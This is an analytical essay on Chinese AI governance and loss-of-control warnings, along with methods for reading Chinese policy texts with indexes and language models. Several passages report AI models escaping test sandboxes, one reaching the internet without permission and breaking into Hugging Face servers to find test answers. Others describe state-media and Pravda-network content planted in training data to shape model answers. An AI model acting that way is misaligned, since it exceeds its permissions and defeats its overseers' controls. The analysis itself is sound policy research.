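Even if Liang is sincere, the state may not share his goal. It could value DeepSeek as a source of cheap models for industry, as proof that American controls have failed, or as a national champion. In July 2026 officials gave DeepSeek permission to buy H200s, which suggests that they valued its work, but they limited the number, as they did for Alibaba and ByteDance. If the state had adopted Liang's goal, it would more likely have given DeepSeek priority over the other two companies.

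### Where specialists stood in late 2026

For years, several Western experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that neither its government nor its companies were putting serious money and computing power into AGI. Thompson consulted a dozen specialists and found that this certainty was weakening by September 2026. He points to Liang's comments and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

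Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese firms were more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believed. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as a goal, and other companies discuss self-improvement on earnings calls. But Chorzempa called himself an outlier, so the consensus had not changed. He also thought these firms saw themselves as fast followers who could borrow American solutions to safety problems.

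Nearly everything that changed minds concerned companies. On the state, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment still described Xi's view of AI as a technology that helps a huge range of industries. He told Thompson that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about", which Thompson's heading for this part of the interview understates by calling AI one of many Chinese technology bets. Sheehan thinks the difference is that Chinese leaders, unlike Americans, don't ask of every new result whether AGI is close. This is plausible as a description of policy documents, but nobody outside the leadership can check what its members ask in private.

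Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab raises a problem for both camps. She finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to develop slowly from robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself in a data centre. Each view fits what the country has, which is factories in China and chips in the United States. If she is right, an American analyst who looks for a Chinese AGI programme by counting chips and large training runs could miss one that looks like a robotics subsidy. That would be similar to the mistake of the wartime analysts who watched the French coast and missed North Africa.

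## Qiushi's 2026 warning that AI could escape human control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, published a warning that AI might come to threaten human survival. Foreign readers paid close attention because part of the American argument over AI safety depends on what China wants. Thompson often hears people argue that the United States should slow AI development but can't unless China does, and that China won't. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, they may be more willing to slow down than this argument assumes. But the argument may be right if they allow such warnings mainly to weaken American export controls.

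The warning is one sentence in the seventeen paragraphs of *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026).

### The sentence in Chinese

The sentence comes near the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders. Qing Yuan starts with forged recordings of politicians, then moves to automated attacks on city water and power systems, and then to military systems whose errors could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan finds it even more alarming that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. The article warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that major risks to human survival might even emerge.

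In the sentence, Qing Yuan treats the signs of escape as a present fact, but the divergent goals and the threat to survival only as future possibilities.

*Qiushi*'s term for the explosion is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and Chinese writers usually translate his phrase as 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*). Chinese speakers use *baozha* for bombs and *baofa* for volcanic eruptions, epidemics and market booms. Two Chinese articles from the same months use *zhineng baozha*: Yu Huashen's *Human Survival Risk and Frontier AI Research* (2026), a column on the Sina website, and DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周* (2026), a report on a paper in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned that a year of AI progress might soon take five weeks. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*,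 notes that some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s term as a looser "intelligence burst".

The context favours the stronger translation. One paragraph earlier, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that their abilities keep leaping ahead. If Qing Yuan had meant only a boom in the AI business, there would have been little reason to add that AI might acquire its own goals during it. But a writer who followed the technical debate closely would probably have used the usual term, so Qing Yuan may have borrowed the idea without caring much about its name. This one term is not enough to show that the Party now expects AI to improve itself in a runaway loop, but either translation of the sentence includes the threat to survival.

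Another word in the sentence, 安全 (*anquan*), can mean either safety or security. Here the danger comes from the AI's own goals, so "safety" fits. Two months earlier Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had also called for stronger AI *anquan*. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), he was worried that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A reader who only counted uses of *anquan* would miss that Qing Yuan was writing about what AI might do by itself, while Chen was worried about what its owners might do with it.

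Qing Yuan's essay never uses the Chinese terms for general AI or superintelligence. People often follow China's pursuit of general AI by searching for such terms, but a search for either one would have missed the strongest warning of the year.

### The standing of Qing Yuan

*Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, though it often identifies its writers precisely. Trivium China (2026) describes an article that spy chief Chen Yixin published in the magazine in April under his own name. Chen listed six threats to China, including foreign-backed subversion and the technology contest among great powers, but not AI escaping its makers. The omission is weak evidence that the leadership is unconcerned, because Chen's job is to watch for human enemies.

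The essay is signed with a short name and no post. This looks like a pen name, though it isn't Qiu Shi, the name the journal's editors use. The essay may represent a ministry's position if that ministry's writing team wrote it, or only what the editors thought suitable to print if a staff writer did. Pen names that scholars have matched to an office carry more weight than one that nobody has explained. Analysts should therefore rank the essay below an article in the editors' name and well below Xi's speeches.

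jacquesthibs mentions the possibility that the essay is the journal's own view and not a shift in policy. Even the journal's own view matters, since editors who work for the Central Committee would hardly print a claim about human extinction that the leadership had rejected. But there is a big difference between a view that leaders allow and one that they have adopted. Officials repeat an adopted phrase word for word, and so far the only close repetition of the sentence comes from *Qiushi* itself.

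On 27 November the journal's website published two excerpts from the essay, less than a minute apart, under the name Shi Shuo Xin Yu, a pun on the title of a fifth-century collection of anecdotes. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* reprints the first part, with the warning unchanged. *Join Hands to Build a Just and Equitable Global AI Governance System* reprints the third part, which contains the recommendations. The website left out the middle part, which has the harshest criticism of the United States.

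This may reflect a softer line after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, or it may be ordinary editing, because a list of problems and a list of solutions make a natural pair of short posts. The second excerpt still opposes stretching national security to cover AI, which an editor trying to please Washington might have cut.

The excerpts add a little evidence because they show that nobody made the editors drop the warning in the eleven days after it appeared, even though foreigners had noticed it. But the two people credited with planning both excerpts, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, had also edited a July commentary on the same subject for the website. The journal's repeated coverage of loss of control may therefore partly reflect the interest of two editors, and an analyst should not count each text as a separate sign of concern among top leaders.

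### What surrounds the warning

In the next sentence, Qing Yuan writes that these dangers all spread quickly across borders and that no country can handle them alone. Qing Yuan thus makes the threat to human survival a reason for international governance, and spends the rest of the essay on who should run it and who is standing in the way.

The essay gives as much space to inequality as to safety. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan writes that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of AI venture capital. Because China calls itself a developing country, this comparison groups China, one of the two leading AI powers, with the countries left out.

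The middle of the essay praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026, as a response to the needs of poorer countries. It then lists faults in existing efforts: negotiations take years, forums duplicate one another, and "individual countries" have imposed round after round of export controls, bypassed the United Nations and formed exclusive little clubs. Qing Yuan doesn't name the United States, but Chinese readers would recognise the reference. According to the essay, this behaviour has seriously eroded trust between the major powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open sharing and joint risk assessment.

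The recommendations are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to begin with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate forecasting, public health, disaster relief and everyday services, and to build trust through small projects that work. None of these would make a frontier model less likely to escape. Qing Yuan also calls for keeping AI under human control and for red lines, without saying what they are, but asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and does not ask anyone to slow down.

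Beijing had already agreed to bolder measures than Qing Yuan proposed. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). The channel would be useful if a model escaped human control. It would have been odd for Qing Yuan to draft an opening offer for the November meeting that proposed less than China had accepted two months before.

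The lack of a call to slow down is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Many American researchers and executives warn that AI could kill everyone but keep building it. A country that is behind also has a reason to dislike a pause, because the leader would still be ahead when it ended. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes official pushback against a slowdown, but finds that people in Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of one without rejecting it, much like their American counterparts.

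### How the official language hardened

Chinese officials had been warning about losing control of AI for more than three years before the essay. The entries below come from The Straits Times, *Qiushi* and its website, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI.

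| Date | Speaker or text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and people need a stop button |
| September 2024 | Safety framework guided by the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Expanded framework | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
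| Later | Expert commentary on the CAC's website | The principle guards against risks to human survival and development |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping, in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| 24 July 2026 | Zhong Yan, on *Qiushi*'s website | Loss of control is a real risk. Elon Musk thinks AI could threaten human survival |
| 16 November 2026 | Qing Yuan, in *Qiushi* | Frontier models show signs of escape, and AI might threaten human survival |

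Most of Qing Yuan's ideas were therefore already in print. The 2025 framework mentioned the sudden leap, and the commentary on it mentioned the threat to human survival. The new element was a statement in the Central Committee's own journal that the first signs had appeared.

Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July is the most authoritative text in the table and one of the mildest. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates the main passage, in which Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI's "endogenous and derivative risks". MIRI quotes another line, about the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In these passages Xi treats loss of control as something governments can prevent with the right institutions, and he does not mention human survival.

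Both *Qiushi* texts repeat Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warning and response almost word for word. They also share a sentence against placing one country's security above that of others. These borrowed phrases show that the writers were loyal and had read the speech. The sentence about human survival is more interesting because its writers did not take it from those passages. They either had permission to go further than Xi or thought they didn't need it.

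The website's July commentary, *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), responded to OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a hacking test in mid-July. The models had no permission to use the internet, but they found a way onto it, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong Yan compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

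Zhong Yan gives both sides of the argument about AI risk. Hinton puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan sides with those who consider the risk real, but says that refusing to develop AI is "absolutely not" the answer. On policy, Zhong Yan argues that Europe regulates so strictly that it stifles innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and neglects safety, as the OpenAI incident proved.

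The July commentary uses the danger to criticise American policy directly. In the November essay, Qing Yuan blames Washington for blocking cooperation but does not accuse it of building unsafe models. Nor does Qing Yuan identify which countries produced the frontier models that show signs of escape. This was prudent, because a claim that only American models escape would already have been false. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

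### An offer to cooperate, or a position for the summit

MIRI's July memo, which predates the essay, sets out the hopeful reading of such statements. MIRI sees a consistent willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Besides Xi and Zhang Jun, it quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. It also cites Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

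Seven of the memo's twelve entries cover leaders, diplomats, or documents that the government issued or signed. The other five cover scholars and a safety institute that some of them help lead. The scholars use the most frightening language. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, warned the UN Security Council about human extinction, but he also signed an American open letter calling for a pause, which no Chinese minister has done. The memo shows that China permits such views and that its government wants to take part in talks, but not that the government would accept limits on its own companies.

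MIRI also chose statements that support its case, so readers can't tell how common opposing statements are. In September 2026 the *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported. The same newspaper had just relayed a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI might destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates that article. A compiler could have used either article, depending on the case they wanted to make.

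The main sceptical reading is that China published the essay to position itself for the Shenzhen meeting three days later. By calling AI a threat to humanity and America an obstacle to cooperation, the essay would have helped Beijing look responsible if the talks failed. The previous summit had made the Shenzhen meeting more important. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thought that summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because both governments had chosen ceremony over action.

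The essay's timing is only weak evidence that it was meant to influence a meeting between Trump and Xi. *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month, and in the autumn of 2026 the two leaders had meetings planned for late September, mid-November and mid-December. Three of the six issues between 16 September and 1 December appeared in the two weeks before one of these meetings, so an essay placed at random had a 50 percent chance of being in one of those three. Suppose that an editor who wanted to influence a meeting would choose one of them with 90 percent probability. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which would raise the probability that the essay was timed to influence a meeting from, say, 33 percent to 47 percent.

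The excerpts of 27 November don't settle the matter either. They appeared after the Shenzhen meeting, too late for a warning meant only for that meeting, but before the next one, in Florida.

The governments' statements in Shenzhen help slightly more. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, and his treasury secretary said people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. If Beijing had published the essay to prepare officials for a deal, it would probably have told them more about the deal once it had one, so the short record is less surprising if Beijing only wanted to look responsible.

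A warning can also serve as positioning and express real fear at the same time, as Soviet warnings probably did during the war scare. The journal's main readers are Party officials, who have no influence on American export rules. Some of them run provinces that are rushing to adopt AI, and they have now read in an approved journal that AI could escape human control.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the best-known Western analysts of Chinese AI policy, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The table supports this. Xi outranks *Qiushi*, but his language was milder, and the commentary on the CAC's website was about as strong but less authoritative. Sheehan's judgement covers only the wording and the outlet's rank, which anyone can check, so it doesn't show what the leaders intend.

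Sheehan's earlier work suggests why he might be careful. In August 2024, he found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress (Sheehan 2024). Two years later, the essay fits that description well. A single text with an unexplained byline also gives him little reason to revise his view that Chinese leaders are less preoccupied with general AI than Americans are.

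### A polite reply about "super intelligence"

A smaller example shows how easily a foreign reader can find agreement where an official has expressed none. The American account of the September summit used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new preferred term for artificial intelligence. When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it, a spokesperson replied that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

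Respecting another government's choice of word means declining to argue about it. The spokesperson did not adopt the word or accept that today's systems are superintelligent or dangerous, and the Chinese version of the reply still uses 人工智能, the ordinary term for AI. The reply had no downside for Beijing, avoided a quarrel on the day after a state visit, and would have been the same whatever Chinese leaders thought about the future of AI.

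People without diplomatic duties could be blunter. ChinaTechNews's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argued that a new label could not hide AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Jiang thinks current models can handle only explicit, repetitive tasks that people can write down as rules. Qing Yuan feared almost the opposite, and both views appeared in Chinese policy journals within two months of each other.

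### What Beijing has done at home

Words about losing control are cheap talk unless someone pays for them. The measures below are the main ones that could count as payment.

| Measure | Cost | Other reasons to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 | Little beyond drafting | They give Chinese companies and foreign partners a common standard |
| Joint guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Engineering work for developers | Customers want agents that they can stop and correct |
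| Outside safety assessments | Little while developers can choose | Buyers like reassurance |
| Research for a general AI law | Little until a law binds someone | Courts and companies want clear rules on liability and data |
| Safety institute, 2025 | Staff and computing time | China gains a counterpart to British and American institutes |
| Incident channel with Washington | Some secrecy, if anyone uses it | Neither side wants to mistake an accident for an attack |
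| Limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, under consideration in July 2026 | Foreign customers and influence | Rivals could no longer copy or study the models |

The agent guidelines are the most practical of these. They require developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and undo improper behaviour. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision with the user. These are sensible precautions against the kind of escape that happened at OpenAI, but a government unaware of the idea of an intelligence explosion would also want them, because any regulator has to deal with agents that make harmful mistakes, such as emptying the wrong bank account.

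A broader AI law is further away. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. China's cabinet had put a draft AI law on its work plan in 2023, but three years later the research has yet to produce one. When a text appears, readers will learn more from its penalties than from its preamble.

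Beijing can impose binding tests when it wants to. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment, which mostly covers what the chatbot tells people, before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The Straits Times' survey of China's preparations for loss of control mentions no equivalent test for models that might escape human control, and no budget or penalty. The standards it describes allow developers to commission outside assessments but don't require them to. The survey could have missed a rule, but it probably wouldn't have missed a compulsory test for frontier models, which would have been its most important item.

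The proposed limits on foreign access would be expensive. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering them ten days before Xi praised openness in Shanghai. A government that feared losing control of AI would have good reason to impose them, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Chinese companies have promoted open models partly as a safety measure, since defenders can inspect and adapt them, and Hugging Face used one from the Chinese company Z.AI to investigate the July break-in. But anyone can also remove an open model's safeguards. The reported plan concerned access from overseas, and a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a Chinese company used it, so the plan looks intended more to protect against foreign rivals than to keep AI under control.

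Other decisions suggest that officials do not fear an intelligence explosion. When they let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips in July 2026, they favoured training new models, the process that would produce an uncontrollable one. Chinese laboratories also talk openly about making AI improve itself. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the stronger translation is right, Qing Yuan says self-improvement could produce hostile goals.

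A government that fears AI might still refuse to slow its own companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown would set China back 30 units. If China slowed alone, American laboratories would carry on, and the expected damage from runaway AI would fall by only 20. If both countries slowed, it would fall by 60. China would lose 10 by slowing alone but gain 30 if both countries slowed, so a government that sincerely feared AI would keep going while it called for international rules. A government that only wanted to appear worried would do the same. Sheehan told Thompson that he considers this prisoner's dilemma real, though he doubts that superintelligence would give either country lasting dominance.

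Precautions that work without American help are therefore a better test of whether China's government fears losing control of AI than a slowdown is. China could require every laboratory to report escapes, test its strongest models before release and keep them off the internet during training, which would be far less of a burden than a pause. A government that was afraid would want these protections whatever Washington did, but it would have little reason to impose them on its own companies if it only wanted to influence Washington.

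Kimi K3 gave Beijing an opportunity to act. The Chinese model got out of a foreign government's sandbox three months before *Qiushi* warned that frontier models were showing signs of escape. *The Straits Times* described the incident a month afterwards and reported no action by Chinese regulators against Moonshot, the model's developer. Regulators may have dealt with the company in private, as officials did with the buyers of Nvidia's chips. If so, Moonshot would eventually behave differently, for example by delaying a release or adding a new kind of test before the next one.

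## Measured tests of analysts and of machine reading

Readers who noticed *Qiushi*'s warning in November 2026 had to judge from experience how unusual it was. Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, tried to replace such judgement with a measurement. Their Policy Change Index is a quarterly number that should rise before the Chinese government changes its priorities. They have also published forecasts based on the index, which outsiders can compare with what happened.

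### How the Policy Change Index works

The index uses the text of *People's Daily* articles and whether the editors put each one on the front page. A program that can predict this placement has learned something about what the Party considers important. If its predictions suddenly become much worse, the Party's priorities may have changed.

Chan and Zhong start with five years of articles. They use 60 percent to train the program and 20 percent to choose its settings, and hold back the rest to test it on articles it has not seen. The program then classifies the next quarter's articles, and the index is the difference between its performance on those and on the held-back articles. They move the five-year window forward by a quarter and repeat the process. Their data contain 1,910,989 articles from 1946 to March 2019, of which 11.8 percent appeared on the front page.

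Because front-page articles are rare, a program that never picked one would still be right 88 percent of the time. Chan and Zhong therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's picks that really were on the front page) with recall (the share of front-page articles that it picked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An example with invented numbers:

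| | Held-back articles from the five years | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| On the front page | 120 | 120 |
| Picked by the program | 130 | 100 |
| Correct picks | 90 | 55 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The index for the new quarter is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22, although plain accuracy has fallen only from 93 to 89 percent. To find out what has changed, a person has to read the 65 front-page articles that the program missed. If many of them are about rural poverty, poverty has probably moved up the agenda. Chan and Zhong interpreted the early 2004 spike this way, as a shift from market reform to farmers and social welfare.

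The index ignores the direction of the difference, so it also rises when the predictions improve, as it did in early 1993. Chan and Zhong's explanation is that reformers and conservatives had been competing for the front page, and the program could not learn a clear pattern until the reformers won. This is plausible, but it means the index treats both a loss and a gain of clarity as a change of policy.

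### Its record

Chan and Zhong credit the index with anticipating the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the reforms of 1978, their acceleration in 1993 and their slowdown under Hu Jintao. The index gave no advance sign of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the stimulus of 2008, and it completely missed the reform freeze after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. They attribute the misses to secrecy, an external shock and political sensitivity. They report no major false alarms, but they do not define how large a rise counts as a spike or how soon a change must follow.

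The lack of a deadline matters for Hu's slowdown because the spike came in the first quarter of 2004, seven quarters before the paper's date for the change, October 2005. If a delay of up to seven quarters is acceptable, a spike in any of 79 of the index's 273 quarters would count as predicting one of the twelve policy changes the paper lists from 1953 to 2015. A spike at a random date would then have a 29 percent chance of looking like a success. Four hits with no false alarms would still be unlikely to come from luck alone.

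But the test did not fairly imitate forecasting. As Chan and Zhong acknowledge, the program's numerical representation of word meanings came from *People's Daily* text up to 2017, so even its reading of 1958 used later information. The test is also hard to repeat, because they have published their code but can't release the newspaper data.

Their real forecasts have had mixed results. In March 2019, Chan and Zhong's *Will China Fold on Structural Issues?* predicted that China would not give in to American demands on technology transfer, intellectual property and state subsidies. The index had not spiked since early 2018, which they took as a sign that Beijing was not changing course. A month later, their updated paper reported a new spike in the first quarter of 2019 but drew the same conclusion. This is defensible, because only a spike driven by articles in favour of market reform would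 have suggested a concession, but it also shows that much of the forecast came from people reading the articles.

*How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, a brief from the Mercatus Center, where Zhong has worked, counts the forecast as a success because the trade talks soon collapsed. However, the deal the two governments signed in January 2020 included Chinese commitments on intellectual property and technology transfer, though not on subsidies. The brief also says that the index detected an unusual emphasis on military power in 2020, months before Chinese and Indian troops clashed. The only 2020 article in the brief's reading list is dated 14 August, two months after the deadliest clash, so it doesn't establish that the warning came first.

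The clearest miss came in 2024. The Policy Change Index's newsletter, *All the Chinese President's Men*, reported that the index was near its all-time low in the second quarter and showed no sign of a major change. In September and October, Beijing launched its largest stimulus since the pandemic. Liu's *China's 2024 economic stimulus* (2025) attributes the stimulus to worsening economic conditions. In December, the Politburo dropped the "prudent" monetary policy it had kept for 14 years, according to Fortune's *China signals bolder stimulus for next year as Trump returns* (2024). As in 2008, the government was reacting to events and had not spent months preparing the public.

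A second index was meant to predict a crackdown on the Hong Kong protests of 2019. In *The "Value" of Propaganda*, Chan and Zhong (2020) trained a program on *People's Daily* articles about the Tiananmen protests to guess an article's date in 1989 from its wording, then gave it articles about Hong Kong. The coverage on 5 August 2019 matched that of 26 May 1989, nine days before the army cleared the square. The Mercatus Center's *Is It Possible to Predict the Timing of a Chinese Military Crackdown* reports that the index returned to that level on 13 and 14 November.

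The army did not move in. On 30 June 2020, Beijing instead imposed a national security law, which *Crackdown* (2020), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, treats as the real crackdown. By that standard, the index correctly signalled Beijing's hostility but got the method wrong and was more than seven months early. The program's only possible outputs were dates from a protest that ended in a massacre, so it could not indicate that a protest looked likely to end differently.

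The project's newest index uses language models to track how the *People's Daily* portrays officials' relations with Xi. Foreign minister Qin Gang's score began to fall in late June 2023, weeks before his removal. But his last public appearance was on 25 June, so the drop may reflect only his absence. Readers of Soviet newspapers found the same kind of clue in 1953, when Beria's name was missing from a list.

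### Language models as readers

Language models can label the subject, tone and target of every article in a newspaper, which a front-page classifier can't do. Researchers usually check these labels against those of human experts. Many use kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports the most relevant recent check. Three experts labelled 200 answers from AI models, and two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged the same answers. When Claude found framing that favoured the Chinese state, the experts' majority agreed 86% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5.5 (precision). But Claude found only 44% of the answers in which the experts' majority saw such framing, and GPT-5.5 found 46% (recall).

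An analyst could mostly trust these models when they apply this label, but should not assume that it doesn't apply when they leave it off. The experts also found the label hard to apply. Their agreement on it was 0.39 on a statistic similar to kappa, compared with 0.97 on whether a model had refused to answer. Some of the judges' apparent misses may therefore be cases on which reasonable people disagree.

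Agreement among several models is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) had three people and three models classify 225 articles about political pressure on the American central bank. Agreement (kappa) was 0.74 among the models but 0.50 among the people. The models may have read more consistently, or they may have learned the same habits from similar training data. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that an American and a Chinese model agreed on 97.9 percent of answers about tensions between their countries. On a sample of 150 answers that deliberately overrepresented difficult ones, the American model matched a human reader 82.7 percent of the time. Most of the differences were small, and the model and the reader took opposite sides in only seven cases.

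*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested how well language models identified the frames, or angles, that journalists gave to the news. Claude scored above 0.6 against the reference labels, about as well as human coders did in their first round. The human coders were more reliable overall because they could discuss their disagreements. Open models scored between 0.45 and 0.52 and often found frames that weren't there.

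False positives are especially harmful when the analyst is looking for something rare. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) checked a model's labels against one person's, using samples with equal numbers of positive and negative examples where possible. In a hypothetical case, a model labels 90 percent of the positives and 90 percent of the negatives correctly. In a balanced sample, 90 percent of the items it flags are true positives. But if only 20 of 1,000 newspaper articles contain a coded attack on a rival, the model will flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 others, so only about 16 percent of the articles it flags contain one.

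*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) shows what machine reading can add when the task is narrower. Its classifier compares pairs of Chinese policy documents and labels the later one as broadening, narrowing or reversing the earlier one. For AI policy under Xi up to 2024, it found 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. Changes of direction were most common in national documents, at 9.7 percent of pairs, compared with 1.6 percent in provincial ones, which mostly continued existing policy. Comparing so many documents by hand would be difficult, and the results count against the impression that Beijing has mainly been tightening control over AI.

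The findings on restrictions are less certain. A spot-check of ten changes that the classifier found in newer documents confirmed eight, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 45 to 97 percent. The classifier could have produced all 86 restrictions by mislabelling just 7 percent of expansions.

Broad labels such as "restriction" or "favours the state" also don't test the reading skills that matter most in this field. A model that takes a sarcastic article literally will count an attack as praise. A model that labels the 1960 article "Long Live Leninism" as criticism of Tito will miss its real target, even though the label fits the words. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how models and people labelled texts from 13 political-science articles under the same instructions. It warns that models may struggle with concepts that are rare in their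 training data. Pen names and the Party's internal set phrases are likely examples.

Researchers could test whether a model accounts for a source's authority by giving it the same text twice, labeled once as a *People's Daily* editorial and once as a *Global Times* column. The label should change the model's estimate of how firmly the text commits Beijing, but not its summary of the text. To test translation, they could use sentences in which 通用人工智能 clearly means either a general-purpose chatbot or human-level AI, and count how often the model chooses the right English term. They would need recent texts, because models were probably trained on historians' explanations of the famous cases and could repeat the answers without working them out.

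### State media in the training data

Language models learn from text on the web, and state media publish a lot of free text there. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched either news scripted by the Party's propaganda authorities or articles from a Party study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

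Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. An AI company that blocked those sites would still leave most of the material in place, because other websites had copied it.

CulturaX is public, but AI companies don't publish their training data. Waight and colleagues therefore gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, so those phrases were probably in their training data. The researchers then trained Llama 2, a small open model, on extra Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other state news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages.

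Commercial models also answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages few foreigners speak, models gave more favourable answers about governments with tighter control of the media when asked in the local language. Waight and colleagues stress that the 37-country result is only a correlation. They began with GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but repeated the main tests of commercial models on the newest ones available at publication.

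The experiments measured models' answers about China, not how accurately they read a document an analyst provides. The danger is probably greater when an analyst asks whether a warning is unusual or sincere, because the model must then rely on what it learned in training. Asking in both Chinese and English is an easy check. Exposure to state media may also be useful, because a model that has memorized the Party's set phrases is better able to detect when an official changes one.

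Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional. But DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items with the help of AI, as "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, the web archive from which CulturaX and many other training datasets derive. The archive also contained material from Glassbridge, a set of pro-Beijing sites that pose as independent news outlets. DFRLab found signs that language models had absorbed some of this content. A page in the archive may still have little effect, because companies filter and reweight what they take from it.

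Chatbots that search the web can be influenced more quickly, since a new page can affect an answer without any training. The risk should be greatest for obscure subjects that few other sites cover. If a chatbot finds thirty copies of one article and reports that thirty sources agree, it has counted one piece of evidence thirty times. Analysts can reduce the risk by giving the model the original text, switching off search, and asking for the pages behind any outside claim.

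### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

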